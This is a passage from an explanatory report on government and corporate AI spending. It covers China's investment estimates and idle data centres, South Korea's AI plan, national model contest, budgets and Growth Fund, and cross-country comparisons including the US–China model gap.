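| Rhodium Group | About $68 billion (implied by its growth rate) | $139 billion | AI infrastructure spending by internet, telecom and AI companies |
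| Bank of America, in The Daily Star | Up to $98 billion | None | All AI capital expenditure |
| China Finance 40 Forum team, in The Korea Times | None | $220 billion | $160 billion in capital expenditure, $60 billion for training and running models |

Moody's and Rhodium's estimates are close, but this is partly chance, since they count different groups of companies. Even an estimate for one group can go out of date quickly. In late 2025 Goldman Sachs expected leading internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in AI in 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026), but ByteDance alone may now spend that much.

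Multi-year plans add to the confusion. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China would spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, according to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026). A month later the NDRC, China's planning agency, cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks between 2026 and 2030. The NDRC's figure is an estimate of investment, not a budget, so it probably includes much of the company spending that Rhodium counts. If so, adding the two would count the same data centres twice. The total also depends on whether chip factories are included. Counting the chip fund's third phase as AI spending would add 344 billion yuan in commitments, though some of the chips may go into other products.

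Currency conversion also changes the totals. Bank of America's 700 billion yuan was worth $98 billion in 2025 but would be about $104 billion at the rate Rhodium used a year later. All the dollar figures in the table use market exchange rates. Economists sometimes prefer purchasing power, which adjusts for what money buys locally. Construction and labour for data centres do cost less in China, but chips are the main expense, and for them the adjustment should go the other way. Guo Jin (郭进, 2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, writes that advanced imported chips cost several times as much in China as abroad. Chinese-made chips need several times the floor space and servers to match them. Converting the whole total by general purchasing power would therefore exaggerate China's AI spending.

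### Where the $139 billion figure came from

In late November 2026 several news sites reported that Chinese AI investment would rise by 103% to $139 billion that year, while Chinese AI models brought in only $10.7 billion. One such report, Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), got the figures through a New York Times article of 20 November, but they come from the Rhodium report on AI financing, which Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright published on 17 September.

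Rhodium's $139 billion is a forecast of company spending, based largely on the companies' own plans. It is not a state budget, though three of the companies are state-owned telecom operators. Rhodium says it surveyed 13 listed firms, but its sample includes Huawei, which is not publicly traded, and omits ByteDance, whose plans Rhodium names as the largest source of growth. The two reported plans for ByteDance differ by about 310 billion yuan, a third of Rhodium's total, so the forecast could be far from actual spending.

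The $10.7 billion is annual recurring revenue for all Chinese AI models (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Recurring revenue usually means current subscription and usage income projected over a year. The $10.7 billion equals 7.7% of the planned spending, but this comparison makes the business look worse than it is, because a data centre earns money for several years and much of its income comes from renting out computing or improving advertising, which model revenue leaves out. Still, the companies' negative cash flows show that they have a real problem. Wright told the New York Times that in the long run, a shortage of money would "be probably more decisive" than the shortage of chips.

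### Idle data centres and duplicated projects

Radar Digital combined Rhodium's figures with a warning from Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. On 25 November, the newspaper's article *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026) criticised local governments for rushing to secure land and resources as if buying an "entry ticket" to the industry. Some local state companies had bought mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with large AI models, and now had trouble finding customers. The newspaper warned that these projects could leave local governments with long-term debts.

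The commentary followed a visit by Xi Jinping to Ulanqab on 16 October, when he warned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions. According to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), the commentary also reported that 71.4% of data-centre rack space nationwide was occupied at the end of June. The newspaper added that local governments can build data centres easily but struggle to find work for them.

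Other figures sound much worse. 赛格大道 cites a state think tank's count that Chinese AI computing centres could supply 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025, but customers used only 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The research institute of Inspur, a server maker, puts average use at about 30%. These figures can all be right, because a rack may be full of chips that do little work. 心智观察所 (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, lists five measures that people call "utilisation", including the share of racks with equipment in them, how hard the chips work, and how much of the computing earns money. It describes a centre in western China that had filled less than half its racks and ran the installed servers at under 30%. So less than 15% of the planned computing was in use, while running the centre cost over 30 million yuan a year.

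The idle capacity is unevenly spread. Guo finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser brands are idle. The western provinces have 32.6% of China's AI computing but only about 11% of demand, and some are too far from big cities for services that need instant answers. Telecom operators make money overall, and the big cloud companies are close to doing so. Local state companies make up much of the loss-making part of the market.

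Local governments still build to meet numerical targets, as they did in the earlier rush to digitalise. According to 赛格大道, they judge a project by its investment, number of racks and total computing power, while companies look at chip-hours, how full the racks are and what it costs to run a model. China had more than 500 AI computing centres by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned one for 1.5 billion yuan. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI in their new five-year plans, while 257 named drones and other low-altitude aviation.

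Local governments are poorly placed to absorb the losses. Official figures show their hidden debt falling from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025. However, Beijing has been replacing it with official local bonds, which are easier to repay but are still debt. The warnings date back to at least October 2024, when The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a glut of AI data centres. In June 2026, *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026), in the Party magazine Banyuetan, described a shortage of computing power alongside idle capacity.

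Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, dispute the broader claim that China's data centres are empty. They mapped more than 1,000 sites with over 24 gigawatts of capacity and found that published estimates of that capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data, so it benefits if earlier figures look poor. Their criticism is still sound, because a national idle rate means little when estimates of capacity vary so widely. The evidence of waste is stronger for particular local centres than for the country as a whole.

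### Does surplus capacity build industries?

Wang accepts that the system wastes money but argues that it has worked before. About 500 electric-vehicle companies started up in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and tax breaks. Roughly 400 closed once subsidies began to shrink and competition grew, and investors lost money. But the survivors had learned to build cars cheaply, and China gained a large export industry. In 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla worldwide.

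She sees a similar pattern in AI models. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive called the competition a significant waste of resources. But the competition cut the price of using a model by more than 90%, and use grew rapidly. Chinese public clouds handled nearly five times as much model input and output in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024.

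The comparison is weaker for data centres. A carmaker with too much capacity can sell abroad, and its engineers keep what they have learned even if the company fails. The owner of a half-empty computing centre with unpopular chips learns less, and the chips lose value every year. Some of the surplus may still prove useful, because demand is growing fast. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* quotes an analyst who attributes the growth in computing power to "genuine and robust industrial demand". But the forecast in its headline comes from the research firm IDC and Inspur, which sells servers. It measures capacity, so it cannot show that customers want it. Guo uses the same number as an estimate of demand when he calculates a national shortage of about 17%.

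Beijing's own remedy is to connect the centres it already has, and in October 2026 it issued guidelines for a national computing network. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist quoted in Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, reports tests in which sites 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that holds outside tests, western centres with good chips could take on work from the coast. The network would help much less where a local government bought chips that few developers want to use because moving a model to them takes so much work.

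## How does South Korea mean to become one of the top three AI powers?

The South Korean government wants the country to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. It plans to build on the country's chip industry, use AI in factories and fund a language model developed entirely in Korea. The budget for this has grown quickly because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two of the three largest makers of memory chips, are paying more tax as worldwide demand for AI raises their profits.

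### The Korea AI Action Plan

The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, approved the Korea AI Action Plan on 25 February 2026. The plan contains 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). It covers AI research and industry, AI use by companies and public services, and what the committee calls an "AI basic society", in which AI supports people's work, welfare and education.

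South Korea's boldest target is to be first in the world in physical AI by 2030, and the government also wants the country to be the leading manufacturing power by then. Both goals are hard to check without an agreed measure. China already installs the most industrial robots, so Korean officials would probably have to use a measure other than robot installations. Their five-year research strategy has a target that is easier to verify, to raise the share of key robot parts made in Korea from 41% to 80% by 2030.

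Some of the other tasks would change the law or public institutions. Schools would have to teach AI at every level, and the armed forces would adopt it sooner. Developers could train models on copyrighted works and pay for them afterwards, unless the owner had explicitly refused. A separate law, the AI Basic Act, sets safety duties for AI companies.

Like China's AI Plus programme, the Action Plan is mostly a list of tasks for ministries. But the Korean government goes further by holding a contest to decide which companies will build the national model.

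### The contest for a national model

The science ministry began a contest to build AI models in 2025 with five teams. It gives them GPUs and data, tests their models in rounds and drops the weakest. Each team must design its model's architecture, build the training data and train the model from scratch, and may not adapt a foreign model.

In the first round, in January 2026, LG AI Research ranked first with judges, with users and on benchmarks. SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage also went through. Naver Cloud scored well enough to be in the top four, but the ministry ruled that its model failed the independence test for weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The ministry then said it would recruit another team, as ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026) reported. Motif Technologies took that place.

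The second round ended on 18 August. Two days later the ministry published more detailed scores, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, set out:

| Test | Maximum | Average of four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Tests by a Korean government agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
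| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

Motif had the best model on the international index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that combines the results of difficult tests, but it still came last overall. Upstage went through without winning any of the five tests. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif's model had done less well on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* reported that the ministry also said no single category had been decisive. The scores were close enough for both statements to be true. The gap between the best and worst team was 5.0 points in the user tests, 4.0 on the benchmarks and 2.4 with the experts.

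The result makes sense if the government mainly wants a model that Koreans will use, but it is harder to defend if the aim is the most capable model. The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, up from 768 in the first half of the year. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in early 2027.

### Is South Korea already third?

The science ministry says that South Korea's best language model ranks behind only those of the United States and China. As evidence, OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that all four South Korean teams' models scored at least 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of the main European and Canadian models, and that only the United States, China and South Korea had models on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026.

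The ministry adds that the gap to the leader is narrowing. In January the best Korean model scored 32 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51, a gap of 19 points. By August the gap was 16 points, with the best Korean model at 47 and the leader, by then Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 63, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*.

But the 47 belongs to Motif, the team that the ministry had just eliminated. The contest scores allow a rough estimate for the other teams. Motif received 11.9 of the 25 points for the index, or about 48%, so the points seem to follow the index closely. If they do, the three remaining teams averaged about 35 on the index, some 28 points behind Claude Opus 5. South Korea would still be third on that measure, though far behind.

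"Top three" can also refer to other rankings. The research strategy aims to raise South Korea from fifth to third in a global ranking of AI competitiveness by 2030, according to 이, in *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*. In Microsoft's ranking of how many people use AI, it was 16th in early 2026. The government could therefore claim success now or after several more years, depending on which ranking it picks. South Korea could also hold third place without getting any closer to the United States, if Europe and Canada make slower progress.

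### GPUs, a computing centre and three megaprojects

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in March 2026 that South Korea had "introduced" 260,000 Nvidia GPUs the year before, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). He was probably counting orders by companies as well as the state, for delivery over several years. A new Hyundai computing project works out at about 110 million won per GPU. At that price, 260,000 would cost nearly 29 trillion won, about three times the government's AI budget for 2026. (A trillion won is about $750 million at the exchange rate of late 2026.)

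The government's own purchases are smaller. For 2027 it proposed to spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin class, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is 385 million won per GPU, so the sum probably includes servers, networking and other equipment. A national AI computing centre will have another 15,000 GPUs for companies and researchers to share. A company set up solely for this project will run the centre, and the state will own part of that company through the National Growth Fund, according to w.media's *South Korea pouring trillions into its AI infrastructure* (2026). Hyundai's project will have about 20,000 GPUs, more than the national centre.

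The government groups much of its other spending into three "megaprojects" for chips, physical AI and AI data centres. It proposed 21.3 trillion won for these and other AI work in 2027. Seoul Shinmun's *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 ‘성장 승부수’ 띄운다[2027년 예산안]* (2026) lists the main items:

| Purpose | Proposed for 2027, in trillion won |
|---|---|
| Korean foundation model, including GPUs | 5.2 |
| Chips | 3.4 |
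| Physical AI | 3.1 |
| "AI for all" services | 2.4 |
| AI education for 3.9 million people | 2.1 |
| Power and water | 2.1 |
| Data-centre technology | 0.5 |

These items come to 18.8 trillion won, so smaller programmes must account for the rest. The largest item for chips is 1.5 trillion won for a new cluster of factories in the south-west. For physical AI, the government will buy about 2,000 Korean-made robots, giving their makers a first market, and pay for trials in eight fields, including farming, ports and care work. Data centres get little public money because companies build most of them. The state pays for test laboratories and Korean-made servers and cooling equipment.

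Electricity may be the harder problem. 이, 조 and 김 (2026) report in *메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조 ‘올인’…호남 반도체 위한 특별회계 신설* that the government plans to put 500 billion won into the national electricity company to help pay for the grid. They add that companies making large investments outside the capital region could receive up to half the cost of their equipment. Part of the AI budget therefore also serves the older aim of spreading growth beyond Seoul.

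"AI for all" would give everyone in the country access to a Korean chatbot and to agents that can, for example, renew a passport or book a train. The science ministry has chosen groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the service, and expects its budget to cover 10 million users a day.

### The AI budget from 2025 to 2027

The government's AI budget rose from just over 3 trillion won in 2025 to 9.9 trillion in 2026. For 2027, the science ministry proposed spending 9.42 trillion won on AI and said this was 57% of AI spending across the government, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion.

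The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, worth 825 trillion won, on 2 December 2026. The ministries then announced their final figures separately, without a new government-wide AI total. The science ministry released only about two pages on its final budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*. Its AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, so the government-wide AI total is probably still close to 16.5 trillion won, unless other ministries' AI budgets changed substantially.

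President Lee Jae Myung used larger figures in his budget speech on 2 November. He promised 21.3 trillion won for the megaprojects and AI, "nearly double this year's amount", and 4.7 trillion for frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Seoul Shinmun's list suggests that the 4.7 trillion is part of the 21.3 trillion rather than an addition to it, because the list includes the money for the national model in the larger sum.

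| Figure for 2027, in trillion won | What it covers | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3 (proposed) | The megaprojects and AI, including chip factories, power and water | Contains most or all of the figures below |
| About 16.5 (implied by the proposal) | AI spending by all ministries | Contains the science ministry's 9.4 |
| 9.4 (final) | AI spending by the science ministry | Contains the 4.6 |
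| 4.7 (proposed), 4.6 (final) | GPUs, data and talent for frontier AI | Inside the science ministry's 9.4 |
| 3.7 (final) | Industry ministry spending on AI in manufacturing and the megaprojects | Contains the 1.5 for the south-western chip cluster |

Adding the president's two sums to the science and industry ministries' final figures gives 39.1 trillion won, nearly twice the largest real total of 21.3 trillion. That total exceeds the 16.5 trillion mainly because it covers more than AI. Without chips, power and water, it falls to 15.8 trillion. Spending under the president's definition nearly doubles, while the narrower AI budget rises by about two-thirds.

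Other ministries also fund AI. The transport ministry's budget for self-driving vehicles rises from 61.8 billion won to 832.5 billion, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI·성장동력 집중… ‘3대 메가’에 119%↑ 3.7조 [내년도 예산안 처리]*. Ministries count their budgets differently. The science ministry's total includes over 8 trillion won from a new Future Fund, which holds extra tax from the chip boom. The industry ministry's main figure leaves out its share of that fund, about 830 billion won, according to Segye Ilbo's *산업부 2027년 예산 13.4조…반도체·자원안보 투자 확대*.

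### The National Growth Fund

The largest sum in South Korea's plans is outside the budget. The National Growth Fund is to supply 150 trillion won over five years to AI, chips, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), 75 trillion won is to come from a state-backed fund managed by the state-owned Korea Development Bank and financed by bonds. Banks, pension funds, other companies and individuals are to provide the other 75 trillion voluntarily.

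The fund can buy shares in companies, invest through smaller funds, build infrastructure and lend at about 2% interest. Of the 30 trillion won planned for 2026, 10 trillion was for cheap loans and only 3 trillion for direct purchases of shares, according to The Asia Business Daily (2025). The announced total therefore includes a lot of money that companies will have to pay back.

To attract private investors, the government put 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget into a first-loss position, which means this money absorbs losses before private money does. The simplest example is the part of the fund open to ordinary savers, which was worth 600 billion won in 2026. Public money can make up as much as 20% of it. Suppose savers put in 80 billion won and the state adds 20 billion. The state bears the first 20 billion won of losses, so savers lose nothing unless the investments fall by more than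 20%. A 30% fall would cost them 10 billion won, or an eighth of what they put in.

The protection depends on the size of the public share. The table shows a fund of 100 billion won with three different shares. The smallest is the share that would result if the government spread its 1 trillion won evenly over the 30 trillion won planned for 2026, which it does not do.

| Public first-loss share | Investments fall by 5% | Investments fall by 20% |
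|---|---|---|
| 20% | State loses 5 billion, others nothing | State loses 20 billion, others nothing |
| 10% | State loses 5 billion, others nothing | State loses 10 billion, others 10 billion |
| 3.3% | State loses 3.3 billion, others 1.7 billion | State loses 3.3 billion, others 16.7 billion |

The "others" can include the state-backed fund, so taxpayers may also carry some of the remaining risk. The first-loss share can reach 40% in a separate fund that will back young technology companies for more than ten years. China's redemption clauses do nearly the opposite by shifting risk onto founders. Korea's approach leaves founders with less risk, but the state can lose more if it backs the wrong companies.

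Savers bought Shinhan Bank's whole quota on the opening day in May, according to *Why young Koreans are less interested in $420 mil. state-backed equity fund* (Lee, 2026). This is good evidence that the protection attracts money, but little evidence of the quality of the investments.

### How much of the money has reached AI?

By 26 November 2026 the Growth Fund had approved 28.3 trillion won, or 94.3% of its target for the year. Those approvals also covered other industries, and the latest included a fuel cell plant and a Korean Air research centre. AI-related firms had received over 8 trillion won in investment and other financial support by the end of November, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The government has promised 50 trillion won for AI and chips over the fund's five years, and plans to provide over 10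 trillion won for AI-related sectors in 2027. The fund is roughly on schedule, but most of the money promised for AI and chips is still to come.

An approved sum is not all public money. The 28.3 trillion includes 2.2 trillion for Hyundai's project at Saemangeum, on the west coast, which will buy the 20,000 GPUs and rent them to Hyundai's own companies for work on self-driving cars and robots. 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*, gives the breakdown:

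| Source | Shares, in billion won | Loans, in billion won |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed fund | 216.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Hyundai companies | 224.8 | None |
| Private lenders | None | 763.3 |

The state-backed fund supplies about 1.2 trillion won, or 55% of the announced sum, mostly as a loan. It supplied a much smaller share, 100 billion of 560 billion won, of an investment in Upstage, one of the three teams still in the national contest.

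A loan also puts the state at less risk than a shareholding of the same size. If Hyundai's GPUs lose value faster than expected, the project company's owners lose money first, and its lenders lose money only if the company cannot repay them. Hyundai's companies own slightly more than half the shares, so they have good reason to use the chips well. It is less clear why a company as large as Hyundai needed cheap state credit to buy GPUs it wanted anyway.

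The government also plans a 20 trillion won sovereign wealth fund from 2027 to make long-term investments in industries including AI, chips, robotics and defence (Lee, 2026, *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*). The fund is separate from the Growth Fund, but both may invest in the same companies.

### Why the government is spending so much

Officials mostly give economic reasons for the goal. South Korea's birth rate is low, its working-age population is shrinking, and its productivity has stagnated. When the Financial Services Commission presented the Growth Fund in September 2025, forecasters expected close to zero economic growth that year. The government hopes that AI and robots will let fewer workers produce more. South Korean companies also already make many of the chips that AI needs, an advantage most countries lack.

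The commission also cited competition from other countries, which were announcing large investments and high tariffs to get ahead in advanced industries. Ryu, the vice-minister, gave a reason closer to national security when he announced the contest results in August. He said that countries had begun to restrict AI exports, which made a capable Korean model more urgent. The economic case would support a large robot programme even if no other country were investing in AI, but it does not explain why South Korea needs its own language model.

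The timing depends on tax revenue. In September the government expected revenue of 880.8 trillion won in 2027, over 200 trillion more than in 2026, largely because of the chip boom. The Korea Times' *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* reports that the government planned to put 162.3 trillion of this into the Future Fund, the amount by which it expected tax receipts to exceed their ten-year trend. It proposed to spend 45.4 trillion of that in 2027 on young people, new industries, the regions, and education and labour, and to hold most of the rest in reserve.

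The science ministry expected 8.3 trillion won from the Future Fund, more than a quarter of its proposed budget. Without that money, its budget would have fallen by about 2.5 trillion won instead of rising by 5.8 trillion. The government might have found the money elsewhere, but much of the AI plan currently relies on chip taxes.

### Is the economy overheating?

Some economists think the government has chosen a bad time to spend more. Kim Woo-chul, a professor of taxation in Seoul, told the Financial Times that the economy was already overheating and that a spending increase on this scale was wholly inappropriate. A Greek report by Newsbeast relays his comments and adds that inflation was above the central bank's target, property was expensive and household debt was rising. The Financial Times also saw a political motive, since the president's approval rating had just fallen to a record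 low of 38.9%.

Budget minister Park Hong-geun replies that public spending will raise growth, which will then bring in more tax. He told parliament in October that the Future Fund would also stabilise public finances, because the government would not spend the whole windfall in one year (The Korea Times, *Budget minister calls for 'virtuous cycle' of spending, growth and tax revenue*, 2026). The government expects its deficit, on its main measure, to fall from 3.9% of GDP in 2026 to 0.1% in 2027, and public debt to fall from 51.6% to 48.3% (김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*).

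Those numbers are better evidence against a worry about debt than against Kim's, because spending can push up prices even when taxes cover it. But AI spending is less likely to raise Korean prices than spending on construction and local subsidies, because a good part of the AI money buys Nvidia chips from abroad and adds little to demand at home.

The main opposition party, the People Power Party, wanted to use the windfall to pay off government debt. The final deal kept the Future Fund, but officials may alter its planned spending by up to 20% without parliament's approval, instead of 30%, and may use any surplus to redeem government bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). The parties also cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39.4 trillion, according to a summary of a Yonhap report in Head Topics' *2027년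 예산안 825조 원 규모로 시한 내 가결, 역대 최대 증액*.

### What if the chip boom ends?

The government defines the windfall as money above the normal trend, so officials cannot count on it every year. AI programmes, however, need repeated spending. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the Financial Services Commission, said in March that the AI industry needs regular hardware upgrades as well as a large initial investment. The 10,000 GPUs bought in 2027 will need replacing within a few years, perhaps when tax revenue from chips is lower.

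Under the September plan, the reserve would hold about 117 trillion won after the first year's spending, and roughly 104 trillion after a planned cut in government borrowing. That would cover a little over two more years of spending at the same rate, if none of it went to fill other gaps in the budget. The reserve may now be larger, since the fund is expected to start with at least 200 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

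A fall in worldwide demand for AI would reduce both the tax South Korea collects from Samsung and SK hynix and the value of the Growth Fund's shares in AI companies. The state would take the first losses on some of those shares. In a country with a more varied economy, revenue and investments would not fall together to the same extent. Share prices fell in November 2026, which made this danger easier to imagine, but they can drop for months without much effect on chip orders.

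### Can a national model compete?

Critics of the model contest say that it spread scarce GPUs among several teams and takes too long to pick a winner, while the best foreign models keep improving. The government has largely accepted this criticism. Ryu said in August that officials agreed they needed to move from picking a few winners to a scheme that could compete with frontier companies. The science ministry expects to link the contest to its new frontier project after the third round in early 2027. The 10,000 new GPUs would be about ten times as many as each team has now.

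That is a large increase for South Korea but a small sum by American standards. The 3.85 trillion won for GPUs is about $2.9 billion, less than half a percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because those companies use their data centres for much more than training new models. Even so, to catch up, Korean developers would probably need to be much more efficient than their rivals, as well as better funded than they are now.

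Motif's result suggests that a small Korean team can get closer to the frontier than its budget implies. Its index score of 47, against 63 for the leader, does not fully support the company's claim that its work proved Korean technology alone could produce a model at the global frontier level.

A Korean model could be useful even if it isn't the best, because hospitals, ministries and the armed forces could keep using it if foreign companies cut off access to theirs. But the country would still depend on Nvidia, whose chips the teams use to train their models. The government hopes to reduce this dependence by investing in Korean AI chipmakers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and the contest judges gave Upstage credit for working with FuriosaAI. For now, though, the science ministry is concentrating on low-power chips for running trained models. If the United States banned chip exports, South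 Korea could still use its national model but would have few ways to train a better one.

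## Are governments spending in answer to one another?

Governments announce large sums for AI, and news reports often rank countries by them. The table gives one recent figure for each of six economies. The shares of GDP are approximate. Where a government has not said over how many years it will spend the money, the share is the whole sum divided by one year's GDP.

| Economy | Public money | Kind | Period | Share of GDP |
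|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | National fund that invests in AI companies | From January 2025, over many years | 0.04% in total |
| South Korea | About 16.5 trillion won ($12 billion) | AI spending by all ministries, as proposed | 2027 | 0.6% in one year |
| United States | Over $5 billion | Federal agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | Total by July 2026 | 0.02% in total |
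| European Union | €20 billion | Planned fund for very large AI data centres | Announced February 2025 | 0.1% in total |
| Japan | Over 10 trillion yen | Grants, investments and guarantees for AI and chips | To fiscal year 2030 | 0.2% a year |
| United Arab Emirates | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) | Abu Dhabi's budget for digital government and AI | 2025–2027 | 0.2% a year |

South Korea appears well ahead because its row covers every ministry, while most of the others cover a single fund or programme. China's row leaves out the state chip fund, local funds, cheap loans and purchases by state-owned telecom companies. Adding just the latest phase of the chip fund would raise China's figure from 60 billion to 404 billion yuan, or about 0.3% of GDP. Japan's figure includes support for chip factories, which South Korea's mostly leaves out. Abu Dhabi's money is for its own government offices,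 and the emirate makes its largest AI investments through state-backed companies such as MGX, which do not publish a comparable budget.

These figures are too different for a fair ranking. The European row depends heavily on which figure is chosen, because the €20 billion fund is part of InvestAI, a plan the European Commission announced as €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The European, Japanese and Emirati figures also date from 2024 and early 2025, so later budgets may have changed them.

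American companies plan to spend far more than any of these governments. In January, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest at least $640 billion in 2026. After their first-quarter results, an early count put the total at about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that it was $720–740 billion by October. The top of that range was slightly lower than in July because Microsoft was waiting for delayed capacity from other companies. The total is about 2.4% of American GDP, and the four companies spend as much in three days as federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

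Most of this money goes on chips and data centres, and the spending is straining even these companies' finances. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to a Financial Times count reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The companies compete mainly with one another for customers, so they would probably spend heavily even if China had no AI industry.

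### What Washington does

The US government has funded research and chipmaking, notably through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. For AI itself, it mostly tries to make private investment easier. The administration titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and promises to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". It also uses export controls to try to slow China. The US may therefore respond to Chinese progress in ways that don't appear in a budget.

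### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models were about six to seven months behind the best American ones in autumn 2026, based on a comparison of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports this estimate and adds that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips.

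Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. But on the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65.

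These percentages depend heavily on which tests go into the average. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. (South Korea's Motif also scored 47 in August, but on an earlier version of the index, so it was not necessarily level with Kimi.) A lead measured in months is easier to interpret, though it depends on release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

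The gap is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The evidence for this estimate is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. If it is roughly right, China stays close to the frontier partly because American models keep improving, not only because of what Beijing spends.

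### AlphaGo and the plans of 2016 and 2017

The best-known case of a government reacting to a foreign advance is South Korea's response to AlphaGo, a program Google DeepMind made to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, when many experts had expected people to dominate the game for years to come. Two days after the last game, the government promised 1 trillion won for AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late.

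The AlphaGo match almost certainly affected when South Korea's government made its promise. Its effect on the amount is less clear, because officials could hardly have designed a five-year programme in two days and some of the money may already have been set aside. South Korea was reacting to what a company's program showed AI could do, and it might have reacted in the same way if a laboratory in Seoul had built AlphaGo.

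China's case is similar. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China, and two months later the State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan. But Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and the government must have been drafting the larger plan well before the match. The 2017 plan's wording is better evidence of rivalry than its date, since the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to move first. The White House had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016.

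### Export controls and self-reliance

Chips provide the strongest evidence that one state's actions changed another's. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 China began a third phase of its chip fund, with 344 billion yuan, much of it meant for AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the same goods the United States had restricted.

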